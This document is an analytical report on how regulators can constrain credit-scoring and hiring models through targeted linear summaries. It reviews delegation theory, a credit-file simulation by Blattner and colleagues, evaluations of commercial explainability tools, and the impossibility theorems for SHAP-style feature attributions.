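When the overseer's worry is disparate impact, the disagreement is a fixed multiple of g(x) − ḡ, the majority's share among people with features x minus its overall share. The multiple affects every possible summary equally, and the constant in z absorbs ḡ. That leaves the problem of approximating g(x). The result is Corollary 1: the best variables are the ones that minimise

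**min over b of the average of (g − b·z)²,**

where g is 1 for a member of the majority and 0 for anyone else. Replacing the share g(x) with the individual indicator g makes no difference, because it only adds the variation in group membership among people with the same features, which no choice of variables can reduce.

This makes the overseer's task much easier than Theorem 2 suggests. To choose the variables, she needs a sample of people with their features and group membership. She doesn't need to know who repaid a loan or performed well in a job, what the developer's model looks like, or even how strongly she dislikes the gap. She needs λ and the outcomes only when she sets the coefficients.

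In the hiring example, the degree accounts for 0.04 of the 0.085 variance in the manager's preferred scores, and the résumé gap accounts for 0.0225. A general-purpose summary would therefore use the degree, which is unrelated to gender. The targeted summary uses the gap, because men are 60 per cent of applicants without a gap and 40 per cent of those with one. This is the same constraint that halved the employer's loss earlier.

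If group membership is available as a variable, no other variable can predict it better. Blattner and colleagues note that the overseer should then regulate the average score of each group and leave the model otherwise free, as Kleinberg and colleagues had concluded in 2019 for algorithms that can use group identity. The same policy works in the hiring example, although the manager's model has no access to gender. The employer's target averages 0.70 overall, 0.74 for men and 0.66 for women. If she demands those averages, the manager loses least by lowering scores where men are overrepresented and raising them where women are, in proportion to the imbalance. Applicants without a degree move from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.3, graduates stay at 0.9, and the employer has exactly the model she wanted. Searching for proxies such as résumé gaps is therefore mainly useful to overseers who can't record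 group membership for the people the model will score, or aren't allowed to use it.

This all assumes that the penalty is proportional to the gap. Blattner and colleagues suggest that with a squared penalty, it could be best to choose variables that matter for both group membership and the outcome. They compare this to *double selection*, a method that Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen proposed in 2014 for estimating the effect of a treatment. An analyst who controls only for variables that predict the outcome may leave out one that strongly predicts who gets treated, and so misestimate the effect. Double selection keeps any variable that predicts either the treatment or the outcome.

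Blattner and colleagues don't prove that the squared penalty calls for such a rule, and in the game with known data it doesn't. Let G be the gap between groups under the developer's preferred model, and let the overseer's loss be the extra prediction error plus λ times the squared gap. If she chooses the coefficients as well as she can, her loss is

λG² / (1 + λq),

where q is the average square of the best linear approximation to (g(x) − ḡ) / (ḡ(1 − ḡ)) in the summary variables. The choice of variables affects only q, and q is largest for the variables that best predict group membership, just as in Corollary 1. In the hiring example G is 0.12, and q is 0.16 for the résumé gap and 0 for the degree. With λ = 5, the loss is 0.072 under a summary on the degree and 0.04 under a summary on the résumé gap.

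Variables that predict the outcome could still be worth including if the overseer writes her rule before she knows the data. A squared penalty is larger on average for an unpredictable gap than for a steady one of the same average size. She might therefore benefit from fixing the weight on a variable that differs between groups and has an uncertain effect on the score, though she would lose some accuracy.

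### If the overseer doesn't know where the disagreement lies

Theorem 2 is mainly useful to an overseer who has a rough idea of the disagreement and has to work with variables she understands. An overseer who knew the disagreement exactly would hardly need the theorem, because she could calculate d(x) − w(x) for every applicant, use it as the only variable in the summary, and bring her loss to zero. But the people who most need a summary may not have even a rough idea of the disagreement, because they can't read the developer's preferred model.

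The objection is serious, but it applies only to the overseer's choice of which variables to include, for which she needs to know where she and the developer disagree. She sets the coefficients by projecting her own target, which requires no knowledge of the developer. If she chooses the variables badly, her loss is no higher than without a rule, because a projection removes part of the disagreement or none of it. For instance, a regulator who wrongly suspects the lender's use of past default demands a coefficient that the lender had already chosen, so her one constraint changes nothing.

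The regulator could also try to estimate the disagreement. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, train a third model to predict the difference between two others. Their method needs only the two models' outputs and produces decision rules that describe where the models disagree. The regulator could fit her own model to data from a downturn, compare it with the lender's, and choose summary variables from the resulting rules. However, a list of rules short enough to read may miss much of the difference, a trade-off that Rida and colleagues acknowledge. She would also have to see the lender's outputs before announcing her own rule, which gives a lender that expects this a reason to submit a model that disagrees less with hers.

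Blattner and colleagues extend Theorem 2 to an overseer who has only a belief about the data when she chooses the variables. She then minimises the expected value of the remaining disagreement:

min over sets of k variables of E[ min over b of ∫ (d(x) − w(x) − b·z)² dμ(x) ].

The expectation is outside the minimum over b, so the formula lets the coefficients depend on the true state. It therefore suits an overseer who must decide early what kind of summary to require but can set the coefficients later. It also works if she is unsure only about the developer's aim, since her coefficients don't depend on it.

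In the two-feature lending model, suppose the regulator knows that the lender's coefficient on one feature differs from hers by 0.20, but not which feature. It is the credit line (x₂) with probability p, and past default (x₁) otherwise. If her summary misses the disagreement, her loss is 0.0084 for the credit line, as before, and 0.20² × 0.25 = 0.01 for past default. Her expected loss is therefore (1 − p) × 0.01 with a summary on the credit line and p × 0.0084 with a summary on past default.

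| Probability that the disagreement is about the credit line | Expected loss, summary on past default | Expected loss, summary on credit line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0021 | 0.0075 |
| 0.50 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 |
| 0.75 | 0.0063 | 0.0025 |

The summary on the credit line is better when p exceeds 0.01 / 0.0184, or about 0.54. At even odds, she should choose the summary on past default, because past default varies more among applicants and a disagreement about it does more damage.

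The size of the possible disagreement matters more than its probability, because the loss depends on the square of the size. If the difference on the credit line were 0.40 instead of 0.20, the loss from missing it would be 0.0336, and the summary on the credit line would be better whenever p exceeded about 0.23. When the candidate variables are uncorrelated, as here, the summary should use the k variables with the highest product of the probability of a disagreement, its squared size and the variable's variance. If two variables have a correlation of 0.6, a summary on either one also removes 36 per cent of the loss from a disagreement about the other.

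The recipe still depends on the overseer's list of suspicions. A disagreement to which she gives zero probability has no influence on the summary, so she will control it only by luck. If she has no suspicions, a general-purpose summary may be a reasonable fallback, because misuse of the variables that drive the score would affect many people's scores. But I would not call it safe, since it misses the entire disagreement in the lending example.

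### If the worst case matters more than the average

This report has so far measured the overseer's loss as an average over the population. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) similarly values an explanation by the expected improvement it allows on a specified decision task. But some overseers care more about the worst thing a model might do than about its average behavior. *Explaining Models* (Yang, Yoder and Zentefis, 2025) finds that a summary can be perfect for someone who cares about averages and useless for someone who cares about the worst case.

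They study a decision maker who must choose one action from a finite list, such as a transport authority deciding where self-driving cars may operate. Her payoff depends on the action, the inputs (such as road and weather conditions) and the output of a true model f, which can be any bounded function. She understands only a smaller family of models, each described by finitely many numbers, such as polynomials of a fixed degree. A summary converts the true model into a member of this family. It must be linear, meaning that the summary of a mixture of two models is the same mixture of their summaries, and it must not change any model she already understands. A least-squares projection meets both conditions.

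The decision maker judges each action by the lowest payoff that any model with the same summary would give.

Suppose first that she maximises her average payoff over the inputs, and that the payoff is separable. For a given action, a separable payoff is a sum of separate linear terms in the inputs and the outputs, so an extra unit of output is worth the same whatever the inputs are. Only the average output then matters for comparing actions. A least-squares projection with a constant term has the same average output as the true model, because its errors average to zero. All models with the same summary therefore give her the same average payoff from each action, so even if she treats the summary as the truth, she does as well as if she understood the true model.

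Suppose that in 95 per cent of road conditions self-driving cars bring a net benefit of 1, and in the other 5 per cent they bring a loss of 10. Their average benefit is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. An authority that cares only about the average would permit them, and reading the whole driving model would not change its decision. It wouldn't need a regression either, because the average is enough, so the theorem supports regression less strongly than it first appears to.

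The projection is also fragile, because it has to use the same distribution of inputs that determines the decision maker's payoff. Yang and colleagues prove that a distribution can be arbitrarily close to the right one and still produce a summary that gives her no guaranteed benefit. For example, the analyst's sample might put 1 per cent extra weight on a single road condition that otherwise almost never occurs. If a model has an output of −99 for that condition and 1 everywhere else, its average in the sample is 0.99 − 0.99 = 0, but its true average is 1. Multiplying all its outputs by any number, positive or negative, leaves the sample average at zero and changes the true average to that number. However, this example depends on outputs of unlimited size. For a score between 0 and 1, the same extra weight can move the average by at most 0.01. The result therefore matters less for overseeing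 credit scores than for regulating machines that can cause enormous losses.

**Worst-case payoff.** Yang and colleagues prove that no summary of the kind they consider can improve the choice of a decision maker who judges each action by its payoff under the worst input. The summary consists of finitely many numbers, while the model has a separate output for each of infinitely many inputs. The output at almost any input can be changed to any value, however extreme, without changing the summary, because changes to outputs at other inputs can offset it. The worst case is therefore as bad after she sees the summary as before. Adding variables to the summary doesn't help as long as their number is finite.

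The result is weaker for models with a limited range of scores and a few types of people. In the earlier example, applicants with degrees score 0.9 on average, and half of them have a résumé gap. If no score can exceed 1, those with a gap must average at least 0.8, so the summary gives them some protection. It doesn't protect small groups, because a tenth of these applicants could all score 0 while the rest score 1, and the average would still be 0.9.

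Some overseers care about averages but aren't sure which population the model will face. Yang and colleagues show that a summary is again useless if the set of populations an overseer considers possible has more dimensions than the family of models she understands. A summary can still help if she can name a few scenarios in advance. For example, a regulator might worry only about the mix of borrowers in good times, the mix in a downturn, and blends of the two. She can ask for the average score under each of the two mixes, and those two numbers determine the average for every blend.

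Outside knowledge can also improve the worst case by ruling out some of the models that share a summary. For example, if a credit score depends only on the number of past defaults and never rises as that number grows, then testing an applicant with the highest possible number reveals the lowest score. Yang and colleagues also suggest replacing the explanation with a recommendation of the best action from someone who understands the model. This works only if the recommendation reflects the decision maker's own priorities, so an overseer who distrusts the developer can't simply rely on the developer's recommendation of its own model.

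### What the worst-case result means for targeted summaries

The overseer in the delegation game can't rely on an average. Her loss, (f(x) − w(x))², isn't separable, because she wants high scores for some people and low scores for others. The two hiring models at the start both average 0.7, but an employer who cares which applicants get interviews has good reason to prefer one to the other.

The worst-case theorem also does not apply directly to the overseer. Yang and colleagues allow the true model to be any function that fits the summary, but in the delegation game the developer has a known aim and fills in everything outside the summary as it prefers. Once the overseer has set the coefficients, she can work out the whole model from d, w and the chosen variables, including its largest departure from her target. Her knowledge of the developer's aim rules out the other models with the same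 summary, which is the role Yang and colleagues assign to theory.

The guarantee therefore depends on how good that knowledge is. If the developer has an aim she doesn't suspect, many models become possible again, and a summary with acceptable coefficients no longer limits what happens to any small group. Yang and colleagues leave to future work the case where the explainer has its own interests.

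Even when an overseer has full knowledge, following Theorem 2 can leave large errors for the people she most wants to protect. Suppose the regulator and lender differ by 0.20 on the credit line, as before, and also by 0.50 on a feature that only 1 per cent of applicants have, such as a past bankruptcy. If the two features are independent, the credit line contributes 0.0084 to the regulator's average loss, and the rare feature contributes 0.50² × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.0025. A targeted summary with room for one variable therefore uses the credit line, and applicants with a past bankruptcy keep scores about 0.50 away from what the regulator wants. If she cared most about the largest error, she would constrain the rare feature instead and accept errors of up to 0.14 for everyone else.

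## A test on credit scoring

Blattner and colleagues tested their theory on American credit files. They asked whether a regulator does better by constraining a complex model than by requiring a simple one, and whether it helps to focus the summary on where the lender and regulator disagree. They built the model a lender would want and the model a regulator would want, applied each policy to the lender, and measured the results on people whose files they had kept out of the training data. They did this for a regulator who dislikes gaps between racial and ethnic groups and for one who worries about a downturn.

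### The data and the simulated lender

The main dataset holds the files of about 300,000 people who opened a credit card in 2012. Each model predicts whether a person will default on a credit card within 24 months. About 15 per cent of the people in the dataset did. After Blattner and colleagues added flags for missing and unusual values, each file had 518 variables, covering such things as late payments, card balances and recent applications for credit. They trained the models on 80 per cent of the files and tested them on the rest.

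Credit files don't record race or ethnicity, so Blattner and colleagues inferred both from names and addresses. They put everyone they classed as non-white or Hispanic, 19.7 per cent of the sample, into a single minority group. Inferring race and ethnicity this way more often misses minority borrowers who live in mostly non-minority areas, and those borrowers tend to have higher incomes and more education. Leaving them out of the minority group may exaggerate the measured gap, though the researchers doubt that it changes their conclusions.

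The lender uses boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, and the regulator sees a projection of the scores onto five variables and a constant. There are about 305 billion ways to choose five variables from 518, so Blattner and colleagues used the LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. They raised the penalty until only five variables remained. For the general-purpose summary, the regression predicted repayment. For the targeted summary, it predicted whatever separates the two parties, which in the first case is group membership.

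They made the lender comply in three steps:

1. Train the lender's preferred model f and the regulator's preferred model w on the same data.
2. Regress the scores of each model on the five variables, which gives coefficients b_f and b_w.
3. Replace each of the lender's scores f(x) with f(x) + (b_w − b_f)·z, where z contains the five variables and the constant.

For example, under the general-purpose summary in the first case, the lender's predicted default rate has a coefficient of 0.256 on the share of a person's past accounts that were ever delinquent, and the regulator requires 0.143. For two people who differ by 10 percentage points in that share and match on the other four variables, this change reduces the difference in predicted risk from 2.6 to 1.4 percentage points.

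The third step uses the formula in Proposition 1, so the simulated lender makes no choices. The exercise measures how much a five-variable constraint achieves if the lender responds as the theory predicts. It can't show whether a real lender would respond that way or get around the constraint, as in the earlier example with a threshold of 0.70.

### Gaps between groups

Blattner and colleagues set λ, the first regulator's penalty on the gap in average scores, so that the scores from her preferred complex model would be uncorrelated with minority status. They also calculated who would get a card if the lender approved everyone whose predicted probability of repayment was at least 85 per cent. The simple models are linear formulas in five variables.

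The first three columns of figures below come from their results. The last column is arithmetic from those results, explained under the table.

| Model | Approval gap, percentage points | Average score gap, percentage points | Prediction error | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's complex model, no constraint | 4.55 | 10.13 | 0.0934 | 0.1249 |
| Same, general-purpose summary | 0.87 | 4.56 | 0.1025 | 0.1167 |
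| Same, targeted summary | 0.04 | 3.98 | 0.1031 | 0.1155 |
| Lender's simple model | 1.79 | 6.20 | 0.1103 | 0.1296 |
| Regulator's simple model | 1.00 | 3.48 | 0.1142 | 0.1250 |
| Regulator's complex model | −2.33 | 0.92 | 0.1077 | 0.1106 |

The approval gap is the result that Blattner and colleagues emphasise, and it favours the targeted summary strongly. Without a constraint, majority applicants are 4.55 percentage points more likely to get a card. The general-purpose summary cuts this to 0.87 points and the targeted summary to 0.04. (Their introduction says that a simple model reduces the gap by only 1.0 point. The table contradicts this, since the gap falls by 2.76 points under the lender's simple model and by 3.55 under the regulator's.)

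But this regulator's penalty applies to average scores, not approvals. The targeted summary does only slightly better there than the general-purpose one, with a gap of 3.98 points compared with 4.56. The regulator's own complex model would approve minority applicants at a rate 2.33 points higher than majority applicants, so she was not aiming for an approval gap of zero. The figure of 0.04 probably depends partly on where the threshold falls. It is also imprecise, because a gap in approval rates has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points in a test sample of this size.

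A fairer comparison uses the regulator's whole loss, which requires a value for λ. In the theory, the gap falls in proportion to λ and the extra prediction error grows with its square, so λ equals twice the extra error divided by the fall in the gap. Moving from the lender's complex model to the regulator's raises the error by 0.0143 and reduces the gap by 0.0921, so λ is about 0.31. The regulator then gets about 57 per cent of the improvement from dictating the whole model if she uses the general-purpose summary, and about 66 per cent if she uses the targeted one. Most of the benefit therefore comes from constraining the lender at all, and aiming the constraint at the disagreement adds a modest amount.

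The case against simple models is clearer. Both constrained complex models give the regulator a lower loss than her simple model does, and give the lender a lower prediction error than either simple model does. The constraint is still needed, because the lender's unconstrained model gives the regulator almost the same loss as her simple model.

Blattner and colleagues describe the loss of predictive power from the constraint as small, which seems to understate it. Predicting the same risk for everyone would give an error of about 0.130, so the unconstrained model explains 28 per cent of the variation in repayment and the model constrained under the targeted summary explains about 21 per cent. They also tested a logistic regression on a single commercially available credit score, and its error was 0.1031, the same as the constrained model's. In this case, meeting the regulator's demands removed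 the whole advantage that boosted trees on 518 variables had over that score alone.

That comparison also shows that the simple models are weak. A linear formula in five raw variables performs worse than a single commercial score, though that score itself combines many variables. Blattner and colleagues also did not test the short rule lists that Rudin recommends.

The two summaries contain noticeably different variables.

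| Chosen for | Variables |
|---|---|
| General-purpose summary only | Share of accounts ever delinquent; number of accounts ever 60 or more days late; no debt-collection record |
| Both summaries | No balance on record for a recent premium card; no record of debt collection for non-medical bills |
| Targeted summary only | No credit limit on record for a recent premium card; average card limit; a pattern of paying off card balances |

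The general-purpose summary mostly covers past trouble with debt. The targeted summary covers what kind of credit people have and how they use it, which Blattner and colleagues connect to historical exclusion from formal credit markets. But the variables that appear only in the targeted summary are not much better at identifying the minority group. Their correlations with minority status range from 0.17 to 0.21 in absolute value, compared with 0.12 to 0.18 for the variables that appear only in the general-purpose summary.

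The targeted summary may also be weaker than necessary. Its two flags for premium cards are almost certainly duplicates, since they have the same coefficient and identical correlations with default and with minority status to four decimal places. The regulator in effect had four variables instead of five, because the LASSO only approximates the best set. A more careful search might have increased the benefit of targeting.

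### Lending in a downturn

For the second case, Blattner and colleagues added the files of 50,000 people whom lenders had recently turned down for a card. They assumed that all of these people would default in a downturn and that none would in good times. The lender weights its prediction error in a downturn at 20 per cent and its error in good times at 80 per cent, while the regulator cares only about the downturn. The targeted summary therefore uses the five variables that best predict whether a person was among the 50,000.

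The last column below weights the two errors by the lender's preferences. It is calculated from the published table; Blattner and colleagues do not report it.

| Model | Error in good times | Error in a downturn | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's complex model, no constraint | 0.0932 | 0.1778 | 0.110 |
| Same, general-purpose summary | 0.1231 | 0.1564 | 0.130 |
| Same, targeted summary | 0.1246 | 0.1555 | 0.131 |
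| Lender's simple model | 0.1044 | 0.1959 | 0.123 |
| Regulator's simple model | 0.1333 | 0.1752 | 0.142 |
| Regulator's complex model | 0.1305 | 0.1513 | 0.135 |

Targeting adds very little here. The general-purpose summary lowers the regulator's loss from 0.1778 to 0.1564, and the targeted summary lowers it by only another 0.0009. The two summaries share just one variable, the share of accounts ever delinquent, but Blattner and colleagues point out that both describe a history of credit risk. A variable that predicts default in general also helps predict who would default in a downturn.

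The constant, which both summaries include, probably also matters, because much of the disagreement is about the overall level of risk. For a borrower with average features, she raises the predicted default rate from 11.5 to 26.1 per cent under the general-purpose summary and from 15.0 to 26.8 per cent under the targeted one.

Blattner and colleagues conclude that the regulator and the lender both prefer the constrained complex models to any simple model, whichever mix of their preferences determines the simple one. This is right for the regulator, but the table only partly supports it for the lender. The lender loses about 0.130 under the constrained models, which is less than the 0.142 it would lose under the regulator's simple model but more than the 0.123 it would lose under its own.

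Whether both parties gain therefore depends on who sets the coefficients of the simple model. If the regulator sets them, as in the theory, both parties are better off with a constrained complex model. But a real simplicity rule might limit only the number of variables and let the lender set the coefficients. The lender would prefer that rule to either constraint, and the regulator would get the worst outcome in the table, an error of 0.1959 in a downturn. This problem doesn't arise in the first case, because the constrained models are more accurate than the lender's own simple model.

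The constraint also has little effect on who gets a card. Among people who would default in a downturn, the lender approves 64.8 per cent without a constraint, 64.0 per cent under the general-purpose summary and 63.5 per cent under the targeted one. Even the regulator's preferred complex model approves 62.1 per cent of them. The published table gives the approval threshold as 85 per cent predicted repayment, but its figures fit a different rule: every model approves the 85 per cent of applicants with the highest scores. If 28.6 per cent of applicants default in the downturn, the approval rates for defaulters and non-defaulters average 85 per cent under all six models. Under that rule, raising everyone's predicted risk changes no approvals, so the regulator's large gain in accuracy would do little to make lending safer. The gain in accuracy could still matter for interest rates or for the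 capital a bank sets aside.

### What the simulation assumes

In both cases the regulator knows exactly where she and the lender disagree, because Blattner and colleagues defined the disagreement. She sets the coefficients using a complex model that the researchers trained for her on the lender's data. A real regulator would need that data and the staff to work with it. The experiment also doesn't test what happens if the regulator's suspicion about the lender is wrong.

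The assumption about the 50,000 rejected applicants is extreme, since some would surely default in good times and some would repay in a downturn. The assumption also makes the disagreement unusually simple, because a single flag identifies every applicant involved.

The first case has a selection problem as well. Everyone in the main dataset had opened a card, so a real lender had already approved them. The approval gap of 4.55 points could be quite different among all applicants. The ordering of the policies is probably more reliable than the size of the gaps, and it held when Blattner and colleagues repeated the exercise with ten and with twenty variables. But all of these results come from one credit bureau and one year of new cards.

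### Commercial explanation tools for lenders

Lenders already buy software marketed as identifying what drives a credit model. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark et al., 2023) evaluated such tools from seven companies and several open-source ones. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, ran the study with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, two of the three economists who developed the delegation theory, so the study's evidence is not independent of that theory.

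The researchers used about 650,000 files of people who applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012, with 652 variables each. They trained a logistic regression, a small neural network on a few variables, boosted trees and a large neural network, and some of the companies added their own models. Each company then analysed the same models. The tasks followed three duties of American lenders: telling rejected applicants the main reasons for the rejection, checking for disparate impact, and managing the risk that a model fails when conditions change.

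The study judged the tools by three criteria. *Fidelity* means the features a tool names are related to the model's behaviour. *Consistency* means different tools name the same features. *Usability* means the information helps someone do what the regulation requires, such as finding a less discriminatory model.

To test fidelity on disparate impact, the researchers took the features that a tool identified as causing the gap in approval rates and reweighted the data so that both groups had the same distribution of those features. They then measured how much closer to 1 this moved the ratio of the minority's approval rate to the majority's. For the boosted trees, equalising a tool's top three features raised the ratio by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.10 for three random features. Even random features helped because many variables in a credit file are correlated, so a large improvement doesn't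 show that the identified features cause the gap by themselves.

With only the top feature equalised, tools that combined SHAP values with information about group membership beat a random choice 98 per cent of the time. The three tools that ignored how much the model relied on each feature did so only 19 per cent of the time. Two of these altered one feature at a time and recalculated the gap, and the third picked the ten features that together best predicted group membership.

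The third tool's poor result is consistent with Corollary 1, under which the regulator should choose exactly such features, because the reweighting test and the regulator's task are different. The test identifies which features account for the gap in an existing model, and a feature that the score ignores can't account for any of it. The regulator is deciding which features to constrain, and she can narrow the gap by requiring the score to give weight to a feature it had ignored. This is a reason not to use one list for both purposes. An overseer who wants to know why a lender's model produces a gap needs a tool that examines the model.

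Knowing which features drove a gap also did little to help remove it. Two companies recommended dropping the features most responsible and retraining, but Blattner, Stark and colleagues reported that this barely improved fairness and made predictions significantly worse. Automated methods that included the gap in the training objective did much better and gave the lender a range of models that balanced accuracy and fairness differently. One likely reason dropping features helped so little is that a model that loses one record of late payments can recover most of the same information from others. Constraining a projection avoids this problem because it fixes how the final scores vary with a feature, whichever inputs produce that variation.

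The study tested these methods against the duties lenders had at the time, and the law has since changed. Under a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule in force since 21 July 2026, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, although the Supreme Court accepted such claims in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, which applies to home loans. Two lawsuits challenge the rule. *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (Mondaq, 2026) lists filing deadlines up to 12 January 2027 for the one in Washington. Civil rights and community groups filed the other in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

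The high-fidelity tools mostly agreed, especially once the researchers grouped related features. Without grouping, if one tool cited payments that were 30 days late and another cited payments that were 60 days late, they would count as different features, even though the explanations are much the same. Agreement was far lower when companies proposed changes that would get a rejected applicant approved. With the boosted trees, two companies' proposals for the same person shared no features 88 per cent of the time. This may overstate the conflict, since the researchers did not check whether the proposed features were closely related, and there can be several genuine routes to approval.

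The study's results for simple and complex models match the simulation's. The complex models predicted better than most of the simple ones and had smaller gaps between groups. This largely held in a second dataset with a different mix of applicants, where the simple models were no more robust than the complex ones.

FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes the findings as grounds for "cautious optimism". The caution is warranted because some tools did no better than random choice, and the gap between the best and worst tools was larger for complex models, where a lender most needs help. The companies were also at a disadvantage because the data provider had hidden the names of certain features. Because the researchers used real data, they had no list of the true causes of any model's behaviour. They could show that the features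 a tool identified mattered more than random ones, but not that the tool had found the most important ones.

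## What feature attributions can tell an overseer

In FinRegLab's evaluation, the tools that best identified the features behind an approval gap combined SHAP values with information about group membership. Practitioners use SHAP widely, so an overseer who asks a developer to explain a score may well get a list of SHAP values. Overseers can easily read too much into such a list.

### How SHAP divides a score

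SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players and the difference between one person's score and the average score as the winnings.

Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S keep the person's values and the other features vary as they do in some chosen population, called the baseline. With n features, feature i gets

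**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],**

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The factorials are weights, and they make the formula equivalent to a simple procedure. Reveal the person's features one at a time in a random order, note how far the expected score moves when feature i appears, and average that movement over all possible orders. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

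Across all applicants, our baseline, hiring model B from earlier gives an average score of 0.7. It gives 0.2 to an applicant with a résumé gap and no degree. If we reveal the missing degree first, the expected score falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and the gap then lowers it to 0.2. In the other order, the gap lowers it from 0.7 to 0.55, and the missing degree then lowers it to 0.2. The missing degree's attribution is the average of −0.20 and −0.35, or −0.275, and the gap's is the average of −0.30 and −0.15, or −0.225.

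The two numbers add up to −0.5, the difference between this applicant's score and the average. The sum always equals this difference, because in every order the steps lead from the average to the person's own score. This property is called completeness, or "local accuracy" in Lundberg and Lee's paper. They prove that only one method of this additive kind has both this property and two others. A missing feature gets an attribution of zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are.

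For a graduate with a gap, who scores 0.9, the same calculation gives +0.275 for the degree and −0.075 for the gap, even though removing the gap would leave her score at 0.9. The −0.075 comes from the order in which the gap is added first, when the expected score still includes applicants without degrees. If the baseline included only graduates, it would be zero. It would also be zero under model A, so an overseer can learn something from it about how model B treats other people. But a graduate who took it as advice would try to fix a gap that had not lowered her score.

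### Three models with the same attribution

Suppose a score depends on one feature, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and an overseer sees the attribution for a person whose value is 1.

| Model | Outputs at 0, 1 and 2 | Average output | Attribution at 1 | Effect of raising the feature to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Falling | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
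| Flat | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output minus the average, which is 0 for all three models. An overseer who reads the zero as "this feature doesn't matter" is right about only one of them.

More attributions would help an overseer tell the three models apart. When the input is 2, the attributions are +1, −1 and 0. But analysts often summarize a whole model by averaging the absolute values of its attributions, and this average is 2/3 for both the rising and the falling model. It is simpler to run a single test case with the input 2, because the models' outputs are then 2, 0 and 1, which already distinguishes them.

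All three models are straight lines, so even simple models have this problem. For a linear formula with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that feature i's attribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ), where wᵢ is its coefficient. The attribution is zero for a person with an average value, whatever the coefficient is. A positive attribution can mean an above-average value of a feature that raises the model's output, or a below-average value of one that lowers it. An overseer who knows that the formula is linear and knows the feature's average can work out the coefficient from the attribution for anyone whose value isn't average, but she can't do this with a complex model.

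### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Its theorems cover every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which follows the model's slope along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one, are both covered.

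An overseer may want to know how a model's score would change if one feature moved within some range around a person's current value, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. She sees only the attributions and has to answer "raise" or "lower". Bilodeau and colleagues measure how often she is right about the model she does worst on among those that raise the score, and about the one she does worst on among those that lower it. For a sufficiently rich class of models, the two rates can't add up to more than 1, a total she could also reach by tossing a coin, with 0.5 for each.

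The reason is that a complete method depends on an average over the baseline, which includes people far from the applicant. Consider a model that uses only income. Its attribution to income is the applicant's score minus the average score. Suppose the applicant scores 0.5, and half the baseline population has an income within the range of interest and also averages 0.5. If the other half averages 0.3, the overall average is 0.4, so income gets +0.1 whether the score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 across the range or falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Someone can pick any behaviour inside the range and any attribution, then adjust the outputs outside the range to fit both. Yang and colleagues' worst-case result relied on the same freedom to change outputs elsewhere.

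The theorem requires only that some of the baseline lie outside the range and that the class of models include simple functions made of a few linear pieces. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition. But the theorem describes the worst case, and an overseer might reasonably ask how often the attribution misleads in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues examine how often an attribution has the opposite sign to the slope in a very simple family of models, which includes f(x) = ax² − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a person at x = 1, the slope is 2a − 1. If the baseline has an average of 0 and an average square of 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1. The two have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30 per cent of the time. The main text states their proposition too broadly, giving an error rate above 25 per cent for any baseline with an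 average square between 0.5 and 1. If everyone in the baseline is at 0.9, the attribution is 0.19a − 0.1, and its sign is wrong only about 1 per cent of the time. So an overseer asking about small changes should probably request a baseline of people similar to the applicant.

They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one on credit approval) and three of images. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and sampled 20 test cases. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in each direction, recorded the network's output, and checked whether the attribution would have predicted the result. One task was to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output, and the other was to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

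SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. On tabular data, methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input being explained sometimes did much better. These included the plain gradient and LIME, which fits a linear formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input. On images, no method did noticeably better than chance.

### Asking the model directly

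An overseer who can state her question and submit inputs to the model doesn't need an attribution to answer it. For example, she can find out whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score by submitting the same application with a higher income.

An overseer may need several queries to learn whether a model's score changes anywhere in a range of feature values. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that random queries find such a change reliably as long as the output can't jump. Suppose the feature may rise by up to 0.05, the score can't change faster than the feature does, and the overseer wants to detect any change of 0.01 or more. A change of that size has to build up gradually, so the score must differ from its starting value over at least a fifth of the range. The chance that a dozen random queries all miss that part is less than 7 per cent.

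The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features an overseer wants to vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 per cent takes about 20,000 queries. Nobody could search all combinations of 500 credit variables this way. Direct queries are therefore best for an overseer who has a narrow question and can query the model many times.

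### Real models are not arbitrary

The proof uses models constructed to make SHAP fail. A lender's model is trained on real data and may have a structure that makes attributions more informative than they are in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory can't rule this out, which is why they ran the experiments. They suggest that models trained on tabular data may be simple enough for slopes to be a good guide.

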